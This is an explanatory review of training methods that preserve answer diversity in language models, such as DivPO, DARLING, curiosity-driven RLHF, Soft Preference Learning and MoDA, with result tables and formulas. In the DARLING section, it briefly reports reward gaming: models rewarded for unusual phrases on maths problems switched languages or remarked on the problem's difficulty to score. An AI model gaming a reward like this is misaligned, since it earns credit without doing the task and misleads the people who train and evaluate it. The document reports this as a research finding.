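The rewards span 10 points, so with $\rho = 20\%$ the top set contains the summaries that score at least 8 (A, B and C) and the bottom set contains those that score at most 2 (E and F). B is the least probable summary in the top set and E is the more probable one in the bottom set, so DivPO trains the model to prefer B to E. The usual rule would pair A with F. By choosing B instead of A, DivPO accepts a reward 1 point lower to train the model towards a summary it seldom writes.

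Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so they chose most of the preference pairs by rarity alone. The table shows the number of different values per valid answer in 10,000 attempts, averaged over the three attributes.

| Training | Different values per valid answer | Valid answers |
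|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, offline | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6% increase in diversity that the paper's abstract gives for online DivPO is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, online DivPO produced more than six times as many different values as online DPO.

In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower with the reward model. The effect on the stories themselves was smaller. When the untuned Llama model turned the word lists into paragraphs, DivPO's lists led to 15% more distinct words than DPO's, with a reward about 2% lower. The increase in story diversity reported in the abstract is the 74.6% measured on the word lists.

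### Multiplying quality by novelty

DivPO uses rarity only to select pairs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put it into the reward for online training. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which answers to a prompt mean the same thing. An answer's novelty is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

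$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{novelty}(y_i)$$

with novelty scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its novelty is 2/3. The other two jokes have a novelty of 1. If all four have a quality of 3, the rewards are 2, 2, 3 and 3. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from four equally good jokes, whereas DARLING makes the repeated pun less likely.

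The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval and variety by the number of different answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many possible answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise when rewards are close together. DARLING also leaves out this step, so the table includes both methods with and without it.

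| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING's win rate was 6.4 points above GRPO's, but removing the division from GRPO closed 3.8 points of that gap without any novelty reward. The extra variety did require the novelty reward. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DARLING again beat GRPO on both measures, with a win rate of 80.4% compared with 73.3% and 4.26 different answers compared with 2.31. On a set of hard prompts, one of the 8B model's quality scores was slightly lower with DARLING (31.1) than with GRPO (33.9), although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

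NoveltyBench probably favours DARLING, because DARLING uses a classifier trained on the same human annotations as the benchmark's own. The share of distinct four-token phrases, a separate measure, also rose from 92.8% to 96.0%, so this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain.

Li and colleagues also tried rewarding unusual phrases rather than differences in meaning. On mathematics problems, models learned to earn this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the meaning-based reward beat GRPO by 3.5 points on one attempt and by 7.6 points for solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the leads were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

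### Rewarding unfamiliar choices

Curiosity-driven RLHF gives a bonus for individual tokens. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a small network alongside the language model. From the text so far and the next token, it predicts the internal representation that the reference model will compute for the extended text. The reward at step $t$ is

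$$r_t = r_t^{\text{RLHF}} + \eta\, c_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{RLHF}}$ is the usual reward with its KL penalty, $c_t$ is the network's prediction error and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. If the token was the model's most probable choice, $c_t$ is zero.

For example, a model may nearly always follow "The council" with "approved", which earns no bonus. If it samples "overruled" instead and the network predicts the result badly, the model earns a bonus. The bonus shrinks as the model repeats that choice, because the network's predictions improve.

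Sun and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, with ten summaries per post. Semantic diversity in the table is one minus the average similarity they report.

| Base model | Diversity: SFT | Diversity: RLHF | Diversity: curiosity | Reward: RLHF | Reward: curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.462 | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.456 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
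| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.450 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.435 | 0.334 | 0.345 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The curiosity bonus did not lower reward, but it restored only 6% to 18% of the semantic diversity that RLHF had removed. It had a larger effect on wording, producing 15% to 40% more distinct n-grams than RLHF. This fits the design, since an unusual token can earn the bonus without changing the summary's meaning.

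### Splitting the KL penalty in two

A simpler way to keep variety might be to raise $\beta$. When Sun and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.075 with Gemma-2B, the summaries became more varied but received lower rewards. The formula for the optimum predicts this result, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite effect on diversity. The lower reward is a drawback that arises because raising $\beta$ strengthens the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference.

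Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate these two effects. The KL penalty is a difference between two quantities:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the model writes answers that are improbable under the reference policy. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight:

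$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the standard objective. Raising $\alpha$ alone rewards variety without a stronger pull towards the reference. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

For the two good summaries from the previous section, with reference odds of 4 to 1 and a reward 0.1 higher for the common one, the optimum at $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ gives the common summary a 91.6% share. Doubling $\alpha$ takes the square root of these optimal odds, which lowers the share to 76.7%.

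The method also has a DPO-style loss that needs no reinforcement learning. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Slocum and colleagues are especially concerned with disagreement among raters. If 80% of people prefer one answer and the reference policy is neutral between the two, the standard optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the majority's choice odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds are 4 to 1, which matches people's preferences. They found that values of $\alpha$ between the standard setting and 1 worked best, perhaps because some disagreement is only labelling error.

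Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety, but it flattens each token choice separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. In experiments that trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF conversations, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at different temperatures. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. On six of the nine, Soft Preference Learning beat every sampling method tested, including ones that cut off improbable tokens. Large values of $\alpha$ still reduced quality.

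A mathematics problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts per problem, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%.

### Training one model in several roles

A model trained for variety may become less reliable when someone needs a single good answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method called MoDA that makes the variety optional. During training, the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six. The roles have no descriptions. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and GRPO trains the shared model with the reward

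$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + \text{penalties}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

Here $q_i$ is a quality reward, $e_i$ is the answer's sentence embedding and $d_i$ is its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. The weights $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ balance quality and diversity. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

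The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the starting model writes five answers to the same prompt. The threshold is their lowest score plus a fraction of the difference between their highest and mean scores. If they scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is $2 + 0.5 \times (6 - 4) = 3$. A bizarre answer that scores 2.5 then has a gate of 0, so it gets no credit for being different.

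Users can query several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get a single answer. With Qwen3-8B and its reasoning turned off, semantic diversity rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. The test prompts were new but came from Infinite-Chat, one of the training datasets. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but this was measured on answers without a role, so it doesn't show how good the varied answers are.

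Some of the variety also comes from the role labels themselves. The trained model was 77% more varied than the untrained model given the same labels. If that comparison used the same Infinite-Chat prompts, the untrained model with labels scored about 0.27, roughly equal to DivPO's score.

A similarity score can miss whether varied answers fit the prompt. In one printed example, the prompt was to name a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. All six of the original model's answers were *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The six roles gave six different titles, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that doesn't obviously fit the request.

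### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a response to typicality bias. The method changes only the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". A program then picks one answer at random according to the stated probabilities. If a model lists five summaries of an article with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the least typical one appears on average once in 20 requests, whereas ordinary sampling might almost never produce it.

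The approach relies on models having learned more answers than they usually give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites earlier work on opinion questions in which asking a model to describe the spread of answers worked better than sampling it repeatedly. A model that lists five answers also conditions each one on those before it, which may help it avoid repetition.

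Verbalized sampling needs no labels or training, so a team can try it on news immediately. But the model must write five summaries for each one a reader sees, and the probabilities it states may be arbitrary. Li and colleagues cite two evaluations of other prompts meant to increase variety, in which the extra variety often came with lower quality.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Sun and colleagues tested curiosity-driven RLHF outside its training data by training models on UltraFeedback and testing them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. In each cell below, the first number is for ordinary RLHF and the second is for the curiosity-driven version. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of one answer overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more varied answers.

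| Measure | Gemma-2B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, first turn | 6.26 / 6.91 | 6.36 / 6.46 | 4.33 / 4.78 | 6.47 / 6.71 |
| Quality, second turn | 4.45 / 4.45 | 5.15 / 5.46 | 3.10 / 3.57 | 5.47 / 5.45 |
| Quality, overall | 5.35 / 5.68 | 5.75 / 5.96 | 3.71 / 4.18 | 5.98 / 6.08 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.108 / 0.112 | 0.117 / 0.130 | 0.082 / 0.090 | 0.094 / 0.113 |
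| EAD | 0.616 / 0.629 | 0.585 / 0.605 | 0.536 / 0.563 | 0.588 / 0.621 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.438 / 0.396 | 0.485 / 0.462 | 0.470 / 0.392 | 0.449 / 0.396 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.241 / 0.269 | 0.215 / 0.238 | 0.253 / 0.272 | 0.220 / 0.247 |

Curiosity-driven training improved every diversity measure for all four models and slightly raised overall quality. The diversity scores cover ten answers to each question in four categories: writing, role play, science and the humanities. The sampling temperature was 0.7 for writing and role play but 0.1 for science and the humanities, which explains some of the low scores. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 chose the curiosity-driven answers 22% to 33% of the time, which is an advantage only if most of the rest were ties. Two of the curiosity-trained models wrote more varied short stories than their RLHF versions, without any training on that task.

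However, this shift is fairly mild. UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, and GPT-4 judged the answers both there and on MT-Bench, so the standard for a good answer probably changed little. The table also has no SFT models, so it doesn't show how much variety the RLHF stage removed on the new questions.

*Forty Shades of Blue* tests harder shifts and includes retrained versions of DARLING and DivPO. On HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that could explain a dataset, and on PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a new research paper based on earlier papers. Each cell shows semantic diversity, then quality, for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off.

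| Test | No further training | DARLING | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 / 4.58 | 0.335 / 4.00 | 0.380 / 4.87 | 0.470 / 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 / 4.03 | 0.205 / 3.73 | 0.198 / 3.89 | 0.547 / 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155 / 4.25 | 0.192 / 4.03 | 0.233 / 3.96 | 0.176 / 3.96 |

All three methods made answers more varied on all three tests, so training for variety carries over to some extent. But every method lowered quality on the two scientific tasks, and MoDA's diversity gain was large on HypoBench but very small on PreScience. With reasoning turned on, MoDA raised diversity on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800 but cut quality from 4.90 to 3.39. DARLING lost quality on all three tests, although Li and colleagues reported better quality with Llama models. Methods often do worse when researchers other than their developers run them, so the ranking between methods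 is less reliable than the comparison with the untuned model.

Slocum and colleagues tested quality on unfamiliar tasks but measured the diversity of written answers only on new prompts from the training dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only on the tasks they trained on. None of these studies trained a model on preferences for one kind of summary and then measured both diversity and quality on another kind.

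### Cheaper options from the earlier experiments

A team adapting a summariser to news can choose how much variety to give up by choosing between GRPO and DPO, without using a special method. After mixed SFT in the Sheffield experiments, GRPO on Reddit preferences raised Llama's win rate on news slightly and kept its summaries about as varied, while DPO raised the win rate by 11 points but removed about a third of the variety.

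GRPO after pseudo-labelling did better than mixed SFT followed by DPO on both win rate and variety, but it needs a teacher, a reward model and repeated sampling. The increase in variety is unexplained, and the same procedure did badly on cooking questions. A team should therefore repeat the run before relying on it.

Using more teachers targets the stage where the pseudo-labelled students lost variety. The teacher in the earlier example, which opened 95% of its summaries with the decision and 5% with the cost, had an effective number of 1.2 openings. If a second teacher opens 95% of its summaries with the public reaction and 5% with a quotation, an even mixture of the two teachers' summaries has an effective number of 2.4. Mixing $K$ equally used teachers can multiply the effective number by at most $K$, and it adds nothing if they all write alike. They may well do so, since *Forty Shades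 of Blue* cites evidence that different models often give similar answers to open-ended prompts. OLMo 3's Think model, trained on two related teachers, also lost much of its variety at SFT.

Training Llama on a tenth of the synthetic data gave about the same win rate on news as training on all of it, so three teachers could each summarise a different tenth of the articles for less than a third of the original generation cost. Verbalized sampling might also produce more varied summaries from a single teacher.

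No experiment published in 2026 appears to combine diversity-aware preference training with pseudo-labels for a new domain, or to change only the number of teachers. Adding one of the methods above to the end of the Sheffield procedure might not work. Most of the student models there wrote nearly identical summaries after SFT, so DARLING's classifier could put all eight samples in one group. Every novelty score and reward would then be zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. DivPO, likewise, can choose only among answers the model already writes. With either method, the team would probably need more varied SFT data first.
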